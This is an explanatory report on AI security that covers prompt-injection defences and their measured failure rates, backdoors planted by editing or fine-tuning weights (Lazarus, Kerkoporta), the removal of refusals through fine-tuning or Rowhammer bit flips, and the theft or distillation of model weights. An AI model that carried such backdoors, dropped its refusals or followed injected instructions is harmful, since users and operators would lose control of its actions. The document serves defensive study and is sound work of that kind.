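| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, no added safeguards | 1 | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan attacks | 15 | 5.5% |
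| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan attacks | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan attacks | 15 | 8.5% |

As with jailbreaks, repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. The success rate against Opus 4.6 was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If the attempts were independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly succeed, so the model must have resisted every attempt in some scenarios. The two 200-attempt figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. If the test was that small, one scenario would change the result by about seven percentage points. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, so the setting also matters.

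The Gray Swan figures suggest that Opus 5 resists injection better than Astra, but the companies may have used different safeguards or versions of the test. OpenAI's version replays 1,810 attacks from earlier competitions, so it has the same weakness as a fixed list of old jailbreaks.

### Training, detectors, permissions and confirmation

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions come first and the user's second, while text from a web page or tool has no authority of its own. Training includes examples where these sources conflict and rewards the model for respecting the ranking. OpenAI also trains its models against attacks that GPT-Red generates. In OpenAI's tests, the share of indirect injections that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so successes fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. The training is meant to preserve performance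 on legitimate tasks, but an overly cautious model could refuse to follow a manual when the user wants it to.

Detectors look for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Anthropic's safeguards, which include classifiers, were very effective for Opus 4.8's browser agent but much less so for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft also uses spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart to help the model recognise it, though the model could still follow instructions in that text.

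Limiting an agent's permissions works even if the model obeys the attacker. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents an attacker from stealing the data, but it removes useful functions too. An assistant that reads the inbox but can't send anything or open a web page can't answer an email or look up a train time. This rule addresses only data theft, and an agent that can delete files can do damage without sending any data out.

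Another option is to make the agent ask the user before it does anything consequential. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to ask, and tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate started lower and fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while its rate of leaking data was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These tests measured many kinds of unintended outcomes, so they are only indirect evidence about injection.

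A written policy also works only if the model follows it. Software can avoid this dependence by holding every payment until the user approves it. Even then, the user may rely on the agent's own description of the action, and the competition showed that a hijacked agent can give a misleading one. With EchoLeak, there would have been nothing for the user to approve, because the information left when the browser loaded part of an answer.

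### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

With all of these defences, one model can still both read untrusted text and choose the next action. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL, a design that divides the work between two models.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email. The first model sees only this request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the report there. The second model reads the email and returns the address, but has no access to tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no step for deleting anything and the second model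 can't add one.

The email can still supply a false address, so before sending the report, the software checks a policy on which data may go where. The policy might allow the report to go to colleagues but require the user's approval for an address that came from an email. Somebody has to write these policies, and the protection is only as good as they are. Strict policies also bring back frequent requests for approval.

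On AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks for testing injection, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL's design is least suited to requests such as "do everything on the list Bob sent me", where the user wants the document to determine the actions.

Microsoft's FIDES also controls how information flows through an agent. PYMNTS describes the way FIDES prevents injection as deterministic, meaning that fixed rules block an action without a model having to recognise the attack. Neither system can determine whether a document is true. If Bob's email gives the wrong sales figure, a summary of the email will repeat it, so these designs offer little protection against retrieval poisoning.

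### Whether injection can be eliminated

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated. It contrasted this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from everything in the prompt. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged the same month that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

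No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios for browser agents, a large improvement on the models of early 2026. The Decoder suggests that the model may have solved injection for browser agents, but attacks on it succeeded 2.0% of the time in the Gray Swan test, so the problem isn't solved in general. Low success rates also matter less to an attacker who can reach many people cheaply. If 10,000 emails each had the 0.21% success rate from OpenAI's test of Astra, about 21 would work.

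Design-level guarantees are compatible with the NCSC's warning. The NCSC argues that the model may always be vulnerable to manipulation by text it reads, but CaMeL's guarantee comes from the surrounding software, which can block certain actions even if the model is manipulated. The NCSC also recommends designing systems to limit the damage, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

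The guarantee covers only the actions that the policies restrict, and it assumes that the software has no flaws and the user approves nothing harmful, so it does not fully solve injection. For an agent that pays invoices, the protection may well justify losing one task in twelve. A general assistant often has to choose its next step based on what it has just read, so a fixed plan would rule out much of what people want it to do. Its security still depends heavily on the model's trained resistance and on how few permissions it has.

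## Altering the weights

A model's weights store its knowledge, its refusals and its trained resistance to planted instructions. Someone who changes the weights can change any of these for every user of the altered copy, without needing a prompt that looks suspicious.

Weights are also very hard to inspect. A programmer reviewing source code can find a line that deletes files, but a model may consist of 8 billion numbers, and its response to a particular phrase depends on the combined effect of a huge number of them. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, note that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model has no backdoor.

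Attackers can alter a checkpoint, a saved file of a model's weights, before other people download it. People who have a copy of a model can alter its weights, usually to remove its refusals. An attacker who runs programs on the same graphics card as a model may be able to change the weights in the card's memory without changing the saved file.

### Rewriting a single association

Training is the usual way to change weights. Model editing, which researchers developed to correct individual facts, instead calculates new values for a small part of the model.

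Many of a model's layers multiply an incoming list of numbers by a table of weights. Call the table *W*, and let *k* be the list that represents "the capital of Australia" when it reaches this layer. The layer produces *Wk*, which leads the later layers to name a city. Suppose an editor wants it to produce *v* instead, which leads to a different city. The simplest edit changes the table so that any input *x* gives

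new output = *Wx* + (*v* − *Wk*) × (*k* · *x*) ÷ (*k* · *k*)

where the dot is the same multiply-and-add calculation as in the retrieval example. If *x* is *k* itself, the fraction equals 1 and the output is exactly *v*. If *x* has nothing in common with *k*, the fraction is 0 and the output stays as it was. With *k* = (1, 0), the input (0, 1) is unaffected, while (0.1, 0.995) gets a tenth of the change. Practical methods also adjust the edit to disturb common inputs as little as possible.

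In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount how this research became useful to attackers. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used an edit of this type to change single facts, and a year later they changed thousands at once. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to state a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

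BadEdit, published in 2024, treated a backdoor as another association to edit. The attacker links a trigger to unwanted behaviour, just as another edit might link a country to the wrong capital. Zeng and colleagues observe that with later edits of this kind, the attacker loses exact control over the wording as the target text gets longer. That matters little for a one-word falsehood, but an agent's command usually fails if a single character is wrong.

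### Hidden commands in a handful of neurons

Zeng and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found a different kind of edit that does control the wording. They call it Lazarus.

A layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds more or less strongly to the current text, then adds its own fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by that response, to the model's running calculation. Some neurons rarely respond, and removing them barely changes the output. Lazarus rewrites a few of these dormant neurons so that they respond to a trigger and push the model towards outputting the attacker's command, using roughly one neuron per token. A short command can do serious damage because it can fetch and run a longer program.

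The researchers changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for command-line work. The model then produced the planted command in at least 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of those without it. The edit was less reliable in Qwen3.6-27B, where it succeeded in 51.0% of triggered sessions when fitted on a small set of examples and in 83.7% when fitted on about a hundred times as many. The paper calls the larger models "equally vulnerable", which seems too strong for Qwen given these figures.

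The edited Qwen model scored close to the original on a mathematics competition and a set of command-line tasks, so a buyer comparing benchmark scores would have little reason to suspect it. But the attack depends on the software around the model, because each agent program requires commands in its own format. When the researchers tried one edited model in a format it hadn't been fitted to, it produced exactly the right action only 40% of the time.

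According to the paper, Claude Code running Opus 4.5 discovered the central idea autonomously in February 2026, and the researchers then spent months testing it and developing defences before publishing in November. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. This is only modest reassurance because, as the AI policy writer Banerjee points out, victims of sabotage are reluctant to publicise it and attackers have no reason to.

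To use Lazarus, an attacker needs write access to the weights. The most obvious route is to publish an altered model. Many people run versions of open models that a stranger has compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model, so an unfamiliar uploader doesn't look unusual. Companies that build their own models are also exposed, because an employee or an intruder in their storage could alter the weights before deployment.

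### Backdoors trained into coding agents

An attacker with more computing power can retrain the model instead. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security post of 12 November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with that post, measures how well such an attack works.

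The attacker in *Kerkoporta* controls the whole fine-tuning run, unlike someone who plants documents on the web and hopes that a developer collects them. After publishing the model, the attacker doesn't control who downloads it or which agent program they use. The trigger reaches the model later in the result of a tool call, such as the contents of a file that the agent has opened. The model responds with a properly formed tool call, which the agent program runs like any other.

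Syros and colleagues first fine-tuned models on a mixture of normal and poisoned coding sessions, which planted a backdoor but made the models worse at programming. They then briefly trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. This restored most or all of the lost ability and left the backdoor in place.

The backdoor worked in up to 96.2% of triggered trials. This was the best result across experiments with two open models, three agent programs and three kinds of harm, so it indicates what an attack can achieve rather than what an attacker should expect. Some of the tampered models outperformed the originals on standard benchmarks, which could give victims a good reason to choose them.

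Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chatbots, although they expect the difficulty to fall as tools improve. Their models also acknowledged the trigger in their written reasoning before acting on it, and the attack almost disappeared when the researchers left these acknowledgments out of the training examples. An operator could therefore look for them by monitoring an agent's reasoning.

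### Removing refusals from a downloaded model

Someone who has the weights can misuse the model without a hidden trigger by fine-tuning it on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. Each training step adjusts the weights so that the model is less likely to refuse.

Removing a model's refusals through fine-tuning takes far less training than building the model did. Pretraining has already taught the model chemistry, programming and many other subjects, and refusal training mostly affects whether it will share that knowledge. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a handful of examples, for less than 20 US cents. They also found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could weaken its refusals, though less severely, so a company can damage a model's safeguards by accident. *PRISONBREAK* (Coalson,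 Woo and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier attacks on open models that also needed only a small set of harmful text.

OpenAI can screen the examples customers submit for fine-tuning, but nobody screens what people use to fine-tune a model on their own machines. The developer of a downloadable model can't recall copies or see what people do with them. Classifiers don't help much either, since anyone with a copy can run the model without them. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore consider what the model could do if someone removed its refusals.

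Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove by training models to resist harmful fine-tuning, but Qi and others showed in 2024 that several such defences failed after small changes to the attack. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

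That is a large improvement, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. The method also works much better for a narrow subject such as virology than for programming, where finding a security flaw takes nearly the same skills as fixing it, so a developer can't filter out one set of skills and keep the other.

### What happens when one bit of a weight changes

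Language models commonly store each weight in half precision, which takes 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent (which sets a power of 2), and ten give the mantissa, a number from 1 up to 2 that is multiplied by that power.

Coalson and colleagues give the example of a weight of −1.75 × 2⁻⁴, or about −0.1094. Flipping one bit of the mantissa can change the weight to −1.875 × 2⁻⁴, or about −0.117, which would hardly affect the model. Flipping one bit of the exponent can change it to −1.75 × 2¹², or −7,168.

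The jump is so large because of how the computer stores the exponent. It adds 15, so −4 becomes 11, or 01011 in binary. Changing the first digit to 1 gives 11011, which is 27, and subtracting 15 leaves an exponent of 12. The weight is now 65,536 times as large, and the neuron it belongs to can overwhelm the others in its layer.

Bits sometimes change by accident, for instance when a memory chip is faulty. An attacker can also flip bits deliberately with a technique called Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. If a program reads one row very often, neighbouring rows lose charge faster, and some of their bits may flip before the next refresh. The program needs no permission to read or write the neighbouring rows, which may belong to someone else.

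### From image classifiers to language models

For about a decade, researchers demonstrated Rowhammer mainly on the memory of ordinary processors. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that it also works on separate graphics cards, which usually run AI models. They produced eight bit flips across the four sections of memory they attacked on an NVIDIA A6000.

The researchers tested five image classifiers and found that eight flips were more than enough, since a single bit flip in an exponent cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. The worst-affected classifier went from being right 80% of the time to being almost always wrong. This sabotage is crude, and the owner would probably notice it quickly.

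*PRISONBREAK* describes a subtler attack, in which the altered model answers harmful requests but otherwise behaves much as before. Coalson and colleagues tested it on ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Flipping between 5 and 25 bits made the models answer 80–98% of the harmful requests in their benchmark. A model with 7 billion half-precision weights has 112 billion bits, so 25 flips change about one bit in 4.5 billion.

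The hard part is choosing which bits to flip, and the researchers used gradients to help. An early version of their search would have taken about 177 days on one graphics card for a model with 7 billion weights, and they reduced this to about nine days. They also had to search for flips that work well together, because each flip changes the effect of the next.

Those results come from changing the bits directly. In real memory, an attacker can flip only some of the bits, and few of those will be useful. The researchers therefore ran the complete attack on an A6000 graphics card. It succeeded against five models, which then answered 69–91% of harmful requests, and it needed only two vulnerable locations in the card's memory.

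For the attack to work, the attacker's program must run on the same card as the victim's model, with the two taking turns, and the card's error correction must be switched off. The attacker also normally needs to know the victim's weights, although Coalson and colleagues found that flips chosen for one model can work on another with the same architecture and pretraining. This is little help against a proprietary model whose origins are secret.

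An attacker who has the weights of an open model can fine-tune a private copy to remove its refusals, which is much easier than flipping bits with Rowhammer. Flipping bits makes more sense for someone who wants a company's own service to give harmful answers to its customers. The saved file stays intact, so restarting the service from it would remove the change, and investigators who later examined the file would find nothing wrong.

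### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits that let the card repair some errors. In a July 2025 notice, the company pointed out that error correction had stopped the original attack (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026).

A small code shows how this protection works and when it fails. Suppose a computer stores 0 as 0000 and 1 as 1111. If one bit of 0000 flips, giving 0100, the nearest valid pattern is 0000, so the computer can correct the error. If two bits flip, giving 0110, both valid patterns are equally near, so the computer can detect the error but not correct it. If three bits flip, giving 0111, the nearest valid pattern is 1111, so the computer changes the last correct bit and reports a successful repair, even though the stored value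 is now 1 instead of 0.

The cards use a code that has the same limits but takes up much less space, adding one byte of checking information to every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but three may get through unnoticed. GPUHammer produced so few flips that two in the same block were very unlikely.

With error correction off, the attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. GPUHammer had caused 16 per gigabyte. The new flips included 387 cases of two in the same block and two cases of three.

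The researchers could switch on error correction only for the A6000, which they owned. The other three cards were in the cloud, and the provider didn't offer the option. On the A6000, they found 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one silent error that it miscorrected.

Each detected error stops every program on the card and forces a reset. The researchers estimate that an attacker who caused about one such error an hour could make a cloud machine unavailable for more than a fifth of the time.

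The larger danger is that an attacker can take control of the computer. A graphics card keeps tables that record which parts of memory each program may use. If an attacker flips the right bits in a table, their program can reach memory that belongs to other programs. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes an earlier attack of this type, GPUBreach, which could take over the whole system, including AI models running on the card. Someone with that much control can read or replace the model without flipping bits in its weights.

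With error correction off, GPUThor gained full control of the host computer on all four cards, taking just over a minute at most. With it on, the researchers demonstrated full control only on the A6000. Finding suitable errors took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. The silent error gave them control even when the computer restricted which parts of its main memory the card could reach, but the detected errors did so only with that restriction off. After a detected error, the card took about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program, which was long enough for the program to take control.

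The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gained control of all four cards with error correction on, but the paper doesn't support this. The A5000 produced many more multiple flips than the A6000, so it may well be vulnerable too, but nobody has shown that it is.

None of these experiments directly threatens the largest commercial models, which usually run on server cards with a different type of memory, called HBM. GPUThor caused no bit flips on the HBM cards or newer workstation cards that Lin and colleagues tested, though they think future attacks may extend to newer hardware. They did not use GPUThor to alter a language model, so the evidence that bit flips can remove refusals still comes from *PRISONBREAK*, which was tested with error correction off.

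### Which defence protects which moment

No single defence covers all these attacks, partly because the person who holds the weights is sometimes the victim and sometimes the attacker.

| Defence | Checkpoint altered before download | Holder alters own copy | Bits flipped in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | Detects changes made after publication | No protection | No protection |
| Comparison with the original weights | Reveals concentrated edits | No protection | Reveals flips only if someone checks the copy in memory |
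| Backdoor scan | Finds some backdoors | No protection | No protection |
| Filtering pretraining data | No protection against backdoors | Limits what the model can offer without refusals | Limits what the model can offer without refusals |
| Error-correcting memory | No protection | No protection | Corrects single flips |
| Separate cards for separate customers | No protection | No protection | Keeps other customers' programs away |

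A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, so a user who knows the correct one can check that a download matches it. A digital signature adds proof of who published the file. These checks take little effort, and every serious user should make them because they catch tampering on a download site or in a company's storage. But a malicious publisher can easily sign a backdoored model. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that signatures and hashes improve transparency but don't establish that a model behaves safely. Software also normally checks the file when it loads the model, so the check misses any bits that flip in memory afterwards.

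Comparing a checkpoint with its supposed original reveals more. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas Lazarus changes a few neurons a lot. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend that model-sharing sites ask each uploader to declare a base model and then look for concentrated differences from it. This should work well against Lazarus, but it is much less likely to expose a model like those in *Kerkoporta*, because the attacker has really fine-tuned it and the harmful changes are mixed with harmless ones. The comparison also requires a trustworthy original, and there may be none if someone edits the developer's weights before the first release.

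Scanners try to find backdoors without that original. Ordinary malware scanners aren't enough because a backdoored model contains no malicious code, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. Some backdoor scanners search for a short input that forces a fixed output, but an agent's command can depend on a long session. The trigger may not be a fixed string either. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor triggered by the software project a file belongs to, which a search for suspicious words would miss.

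Other scanners examine the weights. Zeng and colleagues used AI agents to build one, and it caught 91.4% of the checkpoints they had edited with Lazarus while wrongly flagging 9.7% of the clean ones. That is impressive for a scanner that never sees the original weights, but it's not accurate enough to use alone. If one checkpoint in a thousand on a public site were edited this way, only about one in 107 flagged checkpoints would be tampered with. In Pogorelec's article, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, says that reliable detection needs the original for comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe.

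Users can also remove neurons that stay inactive on normal text and then fine-tune the remaining model. This older defence seems well suited to countering Lazarus, which uses such neurons, but Zeng and colleagues caution that a given rule for removing inactive neurons won't necessarily eliminate the backdoor. Limiting an agent's permissions is a more dependable defence, as it is against prompt injection.

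Error correction is still worth switching on against attacks in memory, despite GPUThor. It stopped the earlier attacks, and it increased the time GPUThor needs to take control of the A6000 from about a minute to several days. NVIDIA's code uses about 6% of the card's memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, which is why some operators leave it off. Stronger codes can correct more errors, but they use more memory and slow programs further. Lin and colleagues also suggest watching for a sudden rise in corrected errors, though the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. Administrators can also watch for the card replacing faulty rows, but silent errors don't trigger this.

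Giving each customer a separate card removes the easiest way for an attacker to get near someone else's weights. It doesn't stop an attacker whose program runs on the victim's own machine, perhaps inside a software package that an employee installed, so operators also need to restrict which programs may use the card. According to The Hacker News, the GPUThor researchers recommend both measures. Both cost money, because cloud companies share cards to keep them in use. Customers often can't make these choices themselves, so those who rent a card should ask the provider whether anyone else uses it and whether its error correction is on.

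## Stealing or copying the weights

A thief who copies a company's model gains white-box access to it and escapes the company's classifiers and account bans. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models' outputs.

The weights are also worth a lot of money. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief needs only enough computing power to run the model, not the data, chips and training methods that an honest competitor would need to reproduce the weights.

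Weights are easier to guard than some of a developer's other secrets, because nobody can memorise a weights file that takes up terabytes. By contrast, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that knowledge of training methods is spread across source code, documents and people's memories, and that an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

Outsiders can get the whole model only by stealing the file that contains its weights. Without the file, they can try to work out some of the weights from the model's answers, or train another model to give similar answers.

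### Theft of the file

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files publicly, and Meta could not take them back. RAND counts one or perhaps two irreversible leaks of leading models, citing LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak seems to have involved breaking into the developer's computers.

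Public reports are a poor guide to how often weights have been stolen since. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. A thief who uses stolen weights privately also leaves little evidence for outsiders to find.

Some 2026 reports of stolen American AI blur the difference between stealing a model and imitating it. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) says foreign entities are breaking into US networks to extract models, and attributes this claim to a White House memo of 23 April. But the passage Lawfare quotes from the memo is about distillation, training one model on another's outputs, which doesn't require a break-in.

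RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to get access to a weights file, including guessing passwords, bribing staff, tampering with suppliers' software and armed break-ins. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 against real targets. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five groups by their resources and defines a security level (SL) for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

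| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people |
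| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for storage, eight independent layers of security |

A company can't make up for weak security in one area by spending more on another. If an engineer leaves a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine, guards at the data centre won't stop an attacker from stealing that copy.

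The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, sets out requirements for reaching it but doesn't show that any company can meet them.

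Outsiders can rarely tell which level a company has reached. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that these levels are not public and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. A company that allows this fails one of RAND's requirements for SL2. In later work on training methods, RAND is more optimistic and suggests that most leading developers may already follow practices close to its lower levels.

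Anthropic has published more than most developers about how it aims to protect its weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced a security standard meant to stop most non-state attackers, which required two people to approve access to the weights. The standard did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or state operations that target Anthropic specifically. It falls somewhat short of RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

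RAND's levels are guidance that companies can ignore. RAND has also studied how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries. It lists independent powers to verify and enforce compliance as one of the elements that make such rules work.

### Recovering one layer through queries

An attacker who can't reach the weights file may learn something about the weights by querying the model, because the model's last layer is a simple multiplication. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed table of weights to produce a score for each token in the vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, the vector has 4,096 numbers and the list has 32,000.

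Suppose a tiny model has three tokens in its vocabulary and a hidden vector of two numbers, *a* and *b*. Its last layer gives the tokens the scores *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. One prompt produces the scores (2, 1, 3), another produces (1, 3, 4), and another produces (5, 5, 10), which equals 2 × (2, 1, 3) + (1, 3, 4). Every other prompt the attacker tries will also produce a combination of (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 4), so the attacker can conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers. The attacker can also see that the last token's score is always the sum of the other two, which is a fact about the weights.

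The attacker recovers the table only up to an unknown rescaling and mixing of the hidden numbers, because a change in the hidden numbers can offset a change in the table. For example, doubling every weight in the table and halving every hidden number would leave the scores the same.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tested the idea on open models. For one Pythia model, the number of independent lists stopped growing at about 2,048, the true length of its hidden vector. For the smallest GPT-2, whose official length is 768, they counted 757 and found that the model effectively uses only that many dimensions.

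Commercial services didn't return the full list of scores, but some returned the probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By combining these two features, the researchers could reconstruct the whole list. OpenAI gave them permission to test five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Length of hidden vector | Cost of finding the length | Cost of recovering the last layer |
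|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five lengths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers recovered the last layer of ada and babbage almost perfectly, apart from the unknown rescaling and mixing, and then deleted the data.

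No one had previously extracted precise weights from a deployed language model of this type, but the attack recovered only a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the equivalent table would contain about 131 million numbers, roughly 2% of the model. The other layers do more than multiply by a table, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of someone copying the last layer. A competitor could use the length of the hidden vector to estimate the model's total size, which the companies had kept secret.

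OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. A provider can stop customers from adjusting scores, or refuse to combine adjustments with returned probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding the probabilities alone doesn't stop the attack, because the researchers also developed slower versions that work without them. These restrictions remove a useful feature for some customers, such as those who adjust scores to keep an answer in a required format, but most chatbot users wouldn't notice.

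### Imitation by distillation

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model (the teacher), saves its answers, and trains another model (the student) to predict them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same through a paid account, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build rival systems.

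Distillation copies a model's behaviour but not its weights. A teacher that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same answers as a student that multiplies by 6, but the student's single weight matches neither of the teacher's. A real student may also have a different design and far fewer weights. It learns from the teacher's answers to prompts its developer chose, so it may match the teacher at programming but do much worse at medicine.

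A student model needs few examples to learn a particular skill. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original research. An earlier Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), describes military researchers training domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

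Embedding models, which search systems use to compare texts, can be imitated too. In *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), researchers used outputs from OpenAI's and Cohere's embedding models to train their own models to mimic them accurately. An attacker could use such an imitation to test planted documents privately before trying to get them to the top of someone else's search results.

### The 2026 dispute over distillation

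OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation campaigns against their models in February 2026. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions. According to Lawfare, Google described a case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detail. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, which it says used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The campaigns concentrated on programming, tool use and reasoning. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

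Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, information attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't verify the attribution. It also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, since a developer who wants only programming answers has no reason to collect refusals, but Anthropic's post includes no test of it.

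On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that extended the accusation to six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

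Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. It states that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 had been released early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions or a longer period. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download under a permissive licence. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they make the lists unreliable evidence of which model contributed to which.

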